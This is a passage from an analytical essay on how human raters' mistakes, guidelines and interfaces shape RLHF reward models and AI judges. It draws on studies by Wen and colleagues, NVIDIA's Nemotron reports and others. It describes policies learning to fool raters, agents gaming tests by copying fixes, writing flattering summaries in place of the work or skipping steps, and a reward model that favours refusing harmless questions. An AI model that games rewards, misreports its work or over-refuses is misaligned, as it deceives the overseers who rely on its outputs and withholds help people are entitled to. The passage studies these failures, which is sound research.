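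Laboratory participants may use AI less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific found little AI use in a study of its own participants. But Prolific tested people with high approval ratings, who probably cheat less than others. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had warned that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, pointed out that the company has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. Besides using approval ratings, Wen and colleagues took precautions against ChatGPT use on the programming task.

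When raters follow a chatbot, the reward model learns the chatbot's errors instead of theirs. Suppose that 30 percent of raters ask the same chatbot about the polished wrong answer and follow its advice, while the rest accept the answer 65 percent of the time, as before. If the chatbot misses the error, acceptance rises to 75.5 percent. If it finds the error, acceptance falls to 45.5 percent, so most raters now reject the wrong answer. AI use can therefore make a production pipeline better or worse than a study of unaided raters would predict. A strong model might catch most false statistics and still share some other bias with the policy. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, for example, tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to respond like it, more highly than others.

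The usual quality checks work poorly when raters consult a chatbot. Raters who use the same one agree with one another, so they do well on both agreement filters and peer-prediction scores. If the chatbot is better than most people at the gold items, they also earn higher trust scores than raters who work without it. A company might then give more work to raters who submit the chatbot's judgments instead of their own.

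Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Gold items should catch such a person fairly quickly. Random choices also do limited harm. If a tenth of raters chose at random, acceptance of the polished wrong answer would fall from 65 to 63.5 percent, so most raters would still choose it. Sabotage does the most damage on easy comparisons, where the saboteur can tell which answer is worse and honest raters would choose the better one.

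Companies also deliberately build AI judges from raters' work. According to Slashdot's summary, internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic used its raters' work to train a system that rates Google's answers automatically. If such a system supplied rewards in training, errors raters made under GlobalLogic's pay and deadlines could affect the model being trained long after those raters had left.

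## Comparing guidelines, training and interfaces

Good pay and thorough checks can make raters careful, but careful raters still need to know what the company means by a better answer. If its guidelines put friendliness above accuracy, a conscientious rater will choose a friendly wrong answer over a less friendly correct one, and a reviewer who applies the same guidelines will approve the label. Training and the design of the labeling screen also influence which errors raters look for and which they can see.

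### What companies ask raters to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data for InstructGPT. In the final evaluations, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The instructions OpenAI published are from the final evaluations, so a reader who assumes they also applied to the training labels will get the priorities backward.

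Even in its evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice.

Under such priorities, a reward model can learn to favor false answers even when raters spot the errors, because a rater may notice a small made-up detail in a helpful answer and choose it anyway, as instructed. Wen and colleagues' raters judged only whether an answer was correct. Their false positive rate can therefore help predict how often production raters miss errors, but not how often they see an error and decide that other qualities outweigh it.

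Meta removed part of the conflict by training its chat model with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023). The reward came from the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below a threshold, and from the helpfulness score otherwise. Truthfulness had no reward model of its own, so raters still had to weigh a true answer against an appealing one in a single judgment.

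The 2025 guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with NVIDIA's preference data also put overall helpfulness first, but raters must consider accuracy when they score it. Correctness and completeness come second, and clarity third. In one example, about who won the 2024 European soccer championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that gets both right but names England. This is sensible, but it means a model loses little by surrounding a correct main point with false details.

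Two of NVIDIA's rules counter known weaknesses of raters. One tells raters to generally prefer an answer that addresses a false premise in the question, and the other tells them to slightly prefer the shorter answer when two seem tied. Raters who follow these rules should choose the short correction about the coat. A laboratory study whose raters get no such advice may therefore find more flattery and more preference for length than this pipeline would produce. That depends on how closely NVIDIA's raters followed the rules, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

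The same guidelines exclude requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The data therefore has almost no human comparisons on some of the questions where a convincing but wrong answer would do the most harm.

### Leaked rules and changing rules

Safety guidelines can be much more specific. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) quotes from 83 pages of rules that the vendor says were only for internal research. A chatbot must never give medical advice, but should offer a disclaimer and refer the user to a professional. It should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may explain in general terms how people do it.

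Rules like these make labels more consistent, but they also give the policy a simple pattern to learn. If every rater rewards the disclaimer, the policy can raise its score by adding one, whether or not the rest of the answer is sensible. If raters judge a request by whether the user wrote "how do I" or "how do people", the reward model may learn to respond to the wording rather than the user's likely intention.

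Surge told workers that most of the changes in its updated guidelines allowed chatbots to do more than before. Two careful raters could therefore have labeled the same answer differently if one worked before the update and the other after it. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project. A company that pools labels from before and after a revision trains its reward model on judgments made under different rules, whereas laboratory raters normally work from one fixed set.

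### Google's rule against skipping

How much damage Google's 2024 rule does, by making GlobalLogic's contractors rate prompts outside their expertise, depends on who else would have answered.

Suppose one in five raters has medical training and picks the correct answer to a medical question 90 percent of the time. The others are swayed by a polished wrong answer and pick the correct one only 35 percent of the time. If the untrained raters skip the question, 90 percent of the labels are correct, but if everyone must answer, only 46 percent are, and a reward model trained on those labels will score the wrong answer higher. Google could avoid this by giving less weight to ratings where the rater noted a lack of knowledge, but outsiders don't know whether it does. The errors matter less for training if Google uses these ratings mainly for evaluation.

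Other projects let raters decline to judge some answers. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models built by a consortium. The project's raters could discard answers that needed specialist knowledge or that they could not verify with a reasonable internet search. The project capped discards at 40 percent of ranking tasks and 5 percent of rating tasks.

Discarding answers that raters can't verify also creates a problem, because the reward model then gets few labels that penalize unverifiable claims, and the policy can make more such claims without losing much reward. A laboratory study in which raters must judge every item resembles Google's procedure after the change. Wen and colleagues' reading task, where raters could answer "not sure", is closer to the Polish project.

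### How raters prepare

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's team of about 40 raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement on both tasks. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. None of these tests had an answer key, so OpenAI was selecting more for agreement with its researchers and alertness to sensitive content than for the ability to spot false statements.

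It also hired raters from the same vendors without a screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened raters, so there is no sign that screening improved agreement.

The Polish project's preparation was closer to the work. Seventy applicants rated answers, corrected flawed ones, wrote better ones and explained their decisions. The successful candidates then judged 100 gold-labeled samples and received individual reports on their mistakes. They could start only if their agreement with the experts reached a set threshold.

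The ten practice items in Wen and colleagues' study are a poor measure of a person's ability. If the passing mark is 70 percent, someone who is right 60 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of passing a ten-item test but only about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a 100-item test. A short test can catch people who accept everything, but it leaves many mediocre raters in the study.

Written guidelines appear to make raters more consistent. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2's safety safeguards, researchers wrote their guidelines after raters had labeled part of the data. For one model, disagreement then fell from about 8 percent to about 3 percent. The raters also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the drop.

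When raters agree more, the policy may exploit the reward model less or more. Training helps when raters learn to check for errors they would otherwise miss, but it can backfire when they all learn the same checks. For example, raters might have time to check for only three of ten kinds of error. If each rater picks three at random, about 30 percent of them notice any given error, and the reward model learns a modest penalty for every kind. If the company trains everyone to check for the same three, they all miss the other seven, and the reward model learns no penalty for those. Raters still catch as many errors on average, but the policy can now replace the errors they check for with errors the reward model doesn't penalize.

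A shared checklist helps only if it covers the errors that the trained model can still make. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers looked for familiar bugs, but training led the model to make fewer of those bugs and to write incorrect programs that were harder to read.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines steer raters' attention. NVIDIA asked raters of programming answers to check whether the code had enough comments. Those raters mentioned length or detail in 38 percent of their justifications, compared with 31.3 percent for general questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines, but the programming answers were also longer, which gave raters another reason to mention length.

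### One answer, two answers or a rubric

A rater who sees a single answer, as Wen and colleagues' raters did, can miss an error because nothing on the screen contradicts it. A second answer can reveal where to look. If one answer gives the price of a coat as 100 and the other as 96, the rater knows to check the arithmetic. But people comparing answers may also be tempted to decide by the most visible difference, such as length.

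*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging the same legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote memos, drafts and other documents for 30 tasks, at three levels of quality set through the prompt. Fifty-one lawyers judged the documents and could skip tasks outside their expertise. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

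| Measure | Rubric scores | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation overstates how reliable the lawyers' choices were, because Yang and colleagues computed it after pooling all the judgments on a task, which averages out scattered mistakes. Individual choices matched the intended order only two-thirds of the time.

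The better documents also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers regenerated weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons from returning lawyers. They estimate that about 66 percent of the above-chance preference for better documents was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall result would leave a success rate of about 56 percent, little better than that of the rubrics. This figure is rough, and thorough legal work is often longer for good reasons. Still, lawyers who took less than two minutes per choice may have relied on length as a shortcut.

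Raters using a rubric can make a different mistake, awarding points for every listed item while overlooking a flaw in the work as a whole. When Yang and colleagues compared documents of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most criteria did little to distinguish better documents from worse ones. A policy trained on such scores could learn to mention each item without improving the reasoning that connects them.

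The study is weak evidence about rater exploitation because its standard was the quality the researchers had asked the model for, not whether the documents were correct. The model also was not trained to win the lawyers' approval. A polished but wrong memo might do better in a quick comparison than under a rubric that gives a point for the correct legal rule.

Some companies ask raters to rank more than two answers at a time, which multiplies each person's influence. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The Polish project got 55,067 preference pairs from 8,757 rankings. If one rater favors fluent answers, that preference can appear in many labels that look like separate evidence.

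The Polish raters could also write their own answer when none of the four was satisfactory, and the project ranked that answer first. This corrects a weakness of ordinary comparisons, in which the less bad of two wrong answers is still recorded as the preferred one.

### Rating scales

A company that collects scores has to decide how to combine them. The Polish project turned some of its ratings into preference labels by averaging seven scores from 1 to 5, including correctness, fluency, safety and coherence. Under this method, an answer that gets 2 for correctness and 5 for everything else beats one that gets 5 for correctness and 4 for everything else, by 4.57 to 4.14, even if every rater noticed the error. Only about 4 percent of the project's pairs came from ratings, so the effect on its models was probably small, but a company that relied on such averages would be directly rewarding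 good presentation.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer can also magnify errors. Meta's raters chose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure, and its reward model was trained to score two answers further apart when the preference was stronger. Suppose 65 percent of raters confidently choose a polished wrong answer and 35 percent hesitantly choose the correct one. If training ignores the strength of preferences, the reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.6 higher. If training requires a margin of 1 for confident choices and none for hesitant ones, the gap grows to about 1.3.

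How strong a preference raters report may depend on their employer. In comparisons collected for NVIDIA, raters at Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those at Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to be more decisive, but Translated's raters compared answers to different questions, and those answers may have been closer in quality.

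One person's scores can vary widely too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The same person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms. One person scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

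These swings do not seem to be random, so averaging may not remove them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This shows that a company's choice of filter can change what its reward model learns. We can't tell from this result whether the new verdicts are better, because the harm ratings had no gold labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter improves reward models. Part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 on harm has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter will tend to keep such raters.

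The researchers conclude that many raters had no real preference to report. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, although they note that these persisted among people who passed attention checks. It is quite plausible that raters had no preference about a greeting, but less plausible for the coat question, which has a correct answer. A study of factual errors may therefore be less vulnerable to this problem than one about tone or harm.

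### Written reasons and swapped answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether a rater's written reason reflects the choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the pairs, the next screen showed one answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. In four of these ten cases, it showed the answer the participant had rejected.

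Participants objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu swapped the answers after participants had chosen, which left their recorded choices unchanged, so the result does not mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong. Companies also have no reason to swap answers. Many participants may have had only a slight preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels just 56.1 percent of the time. Some also noticed more than they reported on the spot, since 40 percent showed some awareness of the swaps over the whole study.

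The experiment shows that a sensible written reason is poor evidence that a rater chose carefully. The screen design probably contributed, because participants could no longer see the other answer and had to defend the one shown. Keeping both answers visible would help. Wu also recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10 percent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a company that watches only accuracy could easily miss such errors. Which labels were reversed mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30 percent of labels where the answers were closest nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30 percent where the difference was clearest did much less damage. Laboratory studies that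 use only clear-cut comparisons may therefore miss the mistakes that matter most in training.

### Search tools and longer conversations

NVIDIA allowed raters to search the web, which often exposes an invented statistic. But a search won't catch a real statistic that is irrelevant to the question, and finding it online may even make the answer more convincing. Running code has a similar weakness, since a program can pass a rater's few tests and still be wrong. NVIDIA also told raters to leave the links they had used out of their written reasons, so a reviewer who wants to confirm a check has to repeat it.

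Conversations with several turns give raters more to read and more chances to make mistakes. NVIDIA's raters judged only the final answer, but the conversation before it could run to 2,000 words, which takes more than eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who skims the conversation may give a high rating to an answer that sounds right on its own but ignores what the user said earlier.

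Asking for consistency can also lead raters to favor answers that repeat earlier mistakes. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an answer should not contradict the preceding conversation. If an earlier reply wrongly gave the coat's price as unchanged, a final answer that repeats the error is more consistent than one that corrects it. Raters should still score the correction higher for accuracy, but only if they notice the original error.

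Live conversations can compound such mistakes. In the Polish project, raters chatted with models for four to ten turns, choosing the best of three replies each time and continuing from it. A rater who accepts a wrong reply early on may then have to choose among three replies that all build on the error, none of them correct. Wen and colleagues' raters judged each answer separately, so their false positive rates do not include errors that accumulate over a conversation.

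## Comparing the tasks and the sources of reward

Even careful raters with good guidelines make more mistakes on some tasks than on others. Wen and colleagues' raters judged solutions to coding problems and arguments about long stories. Production raters see a much wider mix of requests, most without an answer key. Companies also now get much of their reward from tests and AI judges instead of people.

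### Why laboratory studies use hard questions with answer keys

To count the errors that raters accept, researchers must know which answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore chose two tasks whose answers they could check automatically, which ruled out most writing and advice.

The laboratory studies also needed tasks on which people make mistakes. On easy questions, raters would catch most errors both before and after training, so only a very large study could detect a change.

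The reading questions were hard by design. According to *QuALITY*, the 22 people who wrote them earned bonuses for questions that most readers got wrong in 45 seconds but right without a time limit. For 49.9 percent of the questions in the final collection, most of the readers given 45 seconds answered incorrectly. The answer key is still reliable for these questions, since the majority answer of three new readers without a time limit matched it 89.1 percent of the time.

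Wen and colleagues made the choice harder in one respect. They cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers had voted the most tempting. Their use of matched questions may also have raised the false positive rates, since a question that defeats a model both before and after training may be one where the wrong answer looks unusually plausible. (The effect was probably weak in this study, because the policy saw so little of each story that many of its errors were close to coin flips.)

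These choices are sensible for testing whether an effect exists, but they make its size a poor estimate of the average across ordinary requests. In both reading runs, training multiplied the odds that raters would accept a wrong answer by about 2.7. From a starting rate of 46.7 percent, that is a rise of 23.5 percentage points. If raters accepted only 5 percent of wrong answers to easy questions, the same factor would raise the rate to 12.4 percent, an increase of about 7 points, which is less than a third as large.

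### The prompts in preference datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, which Wang and colleagues describe, shows what raters compare when a company wants labels for a general-purpose model.

| Group | Share of comparisons | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.0% | 1,734 characters |
| Code | 21.9% | 2,101 characters |
| Multilingual | 19.9% | 1,157 characters |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 12.2% | 1,700 characters |

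If every code and science question had an answer key, about 34 percent of the comparisons would be checkable. The real share is probably much lower, since people also ask for explanations, design advice and changes to code that has no tests.

The shares reflect NVIDIA's choices as well as what users want. Wang and colleagues deliberately added specialist groups and balanced the general and science prompts by topic and complexity. They took those prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorts the Australian part of WildChat by topic. Writing accounts for about 33 percent of conversations, seeking information for 20 percent, self-expression for 17 percent, practical guidance for 15 percent and technical help for 9 percent. Raters could look up answers to many of the information requests, but they have no correct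 answer to check a cover letter or a poem against. The mix also varies between groups of users. Practical guidance makes up 29 percent of ChatGPT conversations worldwide, about twice the Australian figure.

Chatbot Arena, whose votes trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, has a different mix of tasks. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 26 percent of new prompts involve coding, 12 percent creative writing and 7 percent math, with some prompts in more than one category. Only 13 percent are long. That reward model therefore learned mostly from short requests before it scored arguments about long stories, which is another reason not to treat the reading run as typical.

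Conversations in these datasets also differ in length. In NVIDIA's data, the conversation leading up to the judged answer averages 3.5 turns. In Arena, 18 percent of prompts belong to conversations with several turns. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 14,000 coding conversations in which users could run the code before voting, and 76 percent of them consist of one request and one reply. Wen and colleagues' single-answer format is closer to these user votes than to NVIDIA's paid ratings.

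The false positive rate has no meaning for comparisons in which neither answer is wrong. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs that both worked. The programs differed in features such as how many comments they had or how they were divided into functions. A policy can still learn to please raters on such pairs, for instance by adding comments everywhere, but a rater who prefers the comments hasn't accepted a wrong answer.

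### How much of the reward still comes from people

Developers now combine several kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards and rubrics. A program assigns a verifiable reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on it. With a rubric, an AI judge scores the answer against a list of criteria and combines the scores. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable and rubric-graded tasks as "now a standard stage of post-training".

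NVIDIA gives unusually detailed accounts of its pipelines. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning for that model used 37 datasets in 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring method. The tasks covered math, code, science, safety, chat and the use of software tools. The next stage used tests to check whether the model had fixed a software problem, and the last stage was RLHF.

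NVIDIA used human preferences at the end of training and also throughout the main stage, through an AI judge that had learned from HelpSteer3, some of the Arena votes and newer human labels. Raters' errors could therefore affect the model even during the stage that NVIDIA named after verifiable rewards.

A later report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), comes closest to stating what share of training relied on human feedback. NVIDIA trained several specialist models, called teachers, and then trained one student model to imitate them. The alignment teacher, which had learned mainly through RLHF, handled 20 percent of the prompts in the first stage of imitation and 30 percent in the second. The second stage was larger, so the overall share was about 27 percent, calculated from the published batch sizes and step counts.

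That is a share of the prompts in one phase, not of all reward. The student had already gone through reinforcement learning with a mixture of human-preference and verifiable rewards. During imitation, it received feedback on every word piece it wrote, so teachers whose prompts drew long answers may have had a disproportionately large influence. No person scored the answers directly, because the alignment teacher had learned from an AI judge.

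DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, relies on people even less. It still uses rules and tests where they work, but for other tasks it no longer trains a conventional reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Instead, the policy scores answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time. The company says this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Raters have less influence as a result, but the model has the same gaps in knowledge when it judges as when it answers. If it answers that an equal percentage rise and fall in price cancel out, it may also approve that answer when it grades.

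*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests instead that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though it also notes how little they disclose. For a particular model, the developer's technical report is better evidence than a general statement like this, but DeepSeek's approach may not be typical. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models available to use as judges.

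Experts increasingly build tasks instead of comparing answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training NVIDIA's model on five sets of tasks from Surge AI's experts, including software engineering, chart reading and work with business documents. An expert who leaves a criterion out of a task's rubric affects the score of every answer to that task, whereas a rater who overlooks an error when comparing answers spoils one label.

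| Source of reward | Typical use | How human error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Math, code, strict formats | Weak tests or a wrong answer key |
| AI judge with a rubric | Complex instructions, reports, office work | Missing criteria, or errors in labels that trained the judge |
| AI judge trained on preference labels | Chat and general helpfulness | Raters' shared biases |
| Expert raters | Specialist comparisons | Errors that even experts miss in the time they have |
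| General raters | Everyday questions and writing | Errors that require knowledge they lack |

### How AI judges inherit raters' errors

An AI judge that reasons before it decides might spot an error that a hurried rater missed, but training on human labels can teach it to ignore that error. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained its judge by reinforcement learning. It treated the ranking and scores in the preference data as ground truth and rewarded the judge for matching them. If most raters chose the friendly wrong answer about the coat, the judge loses reward for choosing the correct one.

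How often this happens is unknown. A judge cannot memorize every mistake raters make, and its own ability at arithmetic may well outweigh their errors. It can more easily learn errors that follow a simple pattern, such as favoring confident or well-formatted answers.

One set of labels can also affect many models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge trained on HelpSteer3 and Arena votes in the same way as the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes reusing the judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's largest model in the series, for a smaller model. A weakness that several models share may therefore come from one group of raters, in which case the models are not independent evidence that the weakness is common.

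Human labels can mislead developers even when they are used only to test a judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a rubric for each research question. The researchers trained it on human preferences between long reports and measured how often its rubrics ranked reports as people had. If the people who compared the reports didn't check the sources, a rubric that penalizes invented sources will score worse on this measure than one that ignores them.

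It is often hard to tell whether a reward model's odd preference came from the raters or from training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a harmlessness reward model, used with Anthropic's 2022 preference data, rewarded refusals to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model penalized the same refusals. Raters may have preferred refusals too often, or the first model may have learned to favor refusals in general from sensible labels on dangerous requests. To find out, researchers would have to ask raters to compare a refusal with an answer to the yogurt question.

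Developers can avoid raters' errors by training a judge on test results instead of human ratings. The judge in *SWE-Critix* (2026) reads the record of an AI agent's work on a coding problem and predicts whether the result is correct. It receives a reward of +1 when its verdict agrees with the tests and −1 otherwise. Such a judge can learn to accept errors that the tests miss, but it doesn't learn a rater's preference for tidy explanations.

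### Ways to cheat without a rater

Automatic checks remove the rater from the reward, but a model can still earn it without doing the task properly. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a model to repair real software and rewarded it when its code passed hidden tests. The correct repair was sometimes still in the project's history, where the model could copy it, so NVIDIA deleted the later history and blocked commands that could download it again. NVIDIA also acknowledges in the report that the final reward can wrongly credit or penalize an attempt.

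Weak automatic tests can also produce errors that fool people. In their programming run, Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of just 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, people accepted more wrong programs. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts, while the full set of tests correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. A weak test can thus miss much the same errors as a hurried rater, and a policy that learns to pass the test may also fool the rater.

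*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes, more optimistically, that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. As with raters' mistakes, this is more plausible when errors are scattered than when the tests have a gap that the policy can find and exploit repeatedly.

### An illustrative reweighting

The reading result can be roughly adjusted for the task mix. Suppose that 10 percent of the prompts a company gives its raters are hard questions with checkable answers, 20 percent are easy checkable questions and 70 percent are open questions. Suppose also that training raises the false positive rate by 24 points on the hard questions and doesn't change it on the others. The overall rise would be 10 percent of 24, or 2.4 points.

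This is reassuring only if nothing changes on open questions, for which there is no answer key and no measurement. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to these questions because raters have the same weaknesses on them, but they didn't test this.

| Assumed change on open questions | Contribution of hard questions | Contribution of open questions | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
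| 5 points lower | +2.4 | −3.5 | −1.1 |
| None | +2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 5 points higher | +2.4 | +3.5 | +5.9 |
| 10 points higher | +2.4 | +7.0 | +9.4 |
| 24 points higher | +2.4 | +16.8 | +19.2 |

If the rise on open questions exceeds about 3.4 points, those questions contribute more to the total than the hard questions do. Uncertainty about the share of hard questions matters much less. With no change elsewhere, the total is 1.2 points if hard questions make up 5 percent of prompts instead of 10, and 4.8 points if they make up 20 percent.

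The effect on open questions could plausibly be large or small. A rater who reads a biographical sketch has no source text to search and may not suspect a made-up date, so false details could easily go unnoticed. But the date may hardly influence which sketch the rater prefers, in which case training would provide little reward for making false dates more convincing. To measure the effect, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a wrong answer, such as any sketch with at least one false statement.

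The calculation also assumes that wrong answers are equally common in both groups of questions, but each group should be weighted by its share of all wrong answers. If the model is wrong on half of the hard questions but only a tenth of the others, the hard questions produce 36 percent of all wrong answers. The overall rise is then 8.6 points instead of 2.4, if nothing changes on the other questions.

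The move to automatic checks has the opposite effect, because hard questions with an answer key are the easiest for a company to take away from its raters. If a program checks half of these questions, they fall to about 5 percent of the prompts that people rate. Raters then judge mainly open questions, where laboratory studies have measured least.

### Long agent tasks

AI agents now work on tasks that take far longer than writing an answer. NVIDIA allowed up to 200 turns for the software repairs in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where a turn might be a command or a change to a file. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it let agents work on a task for up to two hours. A rater who spent 30 seconds on each turn would need 100 minutes to read 200 turns. In five minutes, the rater could read ten. If one turn contained the decisive mistake, ten turns chosen at random would include it 5 percent of the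 time.

Raters are therefore likely to judge a summary or the end product. Suppose an agent prepares a new price list for the shop that sells the coat, but applies a discount to last year's prices because it never opened the current file. The spreadsheet is tidy and the arithmetic is right, so someone who sees nothing else cannot notice the mistake, however much time they have.

Agents do skip steps like this. In a test of office tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, the original model often acted without finding the relevant data or the applicable rule. In 74.3 percent of the tasks, it never opened the email inbox or the workplace chat. Training on tasks that required many steps with software tools reduced this to 41.2 percent. These figures come from records of the model's actions, and the end product alone might not have revealed the omission.

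A summary creates a further problem because the agent writes it. If a rater's approval depends on the summary, training can increase approval by improving the summary without improving the work. Rewards from hidden tests avoid this because they don't depend on what the agent claims about its work.

Such tests are rarely available for office work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes tasks that end in a spreadsheet, a report or an audio file, which must satisfy a human evaluator or an AI judge instead of passing a test. NVIDIA trained its specialist model for office work mainly on examples of a stronger model's work, so raters' mistakes had little direct effect on that training. They could have a larger effect wherever a company rewards agents for products that people approve.

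We have no false positive rate for people who judge long agent tasks. Wen and colleagues' reading task may be a better guide to these judgments than to ratings of ordinary chat, because its raters also faced a confident account of material they had no time to read. But they could search the story for a quotation, whereas a rater who has only a finished spreadsheet cannot search the files the agent used or failed to open.

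An AI judge can read the whole record of an agent's work much faster than a person can. The coding tasks in *SWE-Critix* had tests, so its judge could learn which records end in failure. For office work without tests, a judge would have to learn from the verdicts of people who may have seen only the end product.

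## Comparing one training run with repeated rounds

Wen and colleagues trained each model in a single run and then had people judge its answers. When a company repeatedly collects labels and retrains, bias in the labels can shape the model in each round, but raters also have more chances to notice what the model has learned. A single run can therefore understate or overstate how much the company's final model exploits its raters.

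### How labels become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88 percent chance. Conversely, if raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60 times out of 100, the reward model fits their choices best when the flattering answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher.

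The formula does not distinguish mistakes from preferences. Suppose attentive raters choose the correct answer 70 percent of the time, so the formula scores it 0.85 above the wrong answer. If 40 percent of the labels instead come from people clicking at random, the correct answer is still chosen 62 percent of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. But if that 40 percent all favor the same wrong answer, the correct one is chosen only 42 percent of the time and scores 0.32 below it.

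Random errors also do some harm. Wu reversed preference labels at random and found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16 percent of labels were reversed with a small reward model, and about 33 percent with a larger one. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality, but the small reward model still gave longer answers higher scores, and the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write longer answers even if no rater had asked for them.

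### From one round to five

The idealized result used earlier for flattery, in which training reweights each answer by its reward and then rescales, also covers repeated training. Dividing the probability of flattering answers by that of plain ones cancels the rescaling, so one round multiplies the odds of flattery by *e* raised to the power β times the score gap, where β is the optimization pressure. (Many papers use the letter for the strength of the penalty and divide by it instead. At β = 1 the two conventions agree.)

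With the 60–40 preference and β at 1, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5. If 10 percent of the model's answers are flattering at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. One round raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent of answers. If each round starts from the latest model and the raters' preferences stay the same, the share reaches 46 percent after five rounds.

Five such rounds have the same effect as one round with β at 5. The penalty keeps the policy close to the model that started the round, so if each round starts from the previous round's model, the policy can drift far from the original in small steps. A company can prevent this by starting every round from the original fine-tuned model, in which case the same labels would produce 14 percent each time.

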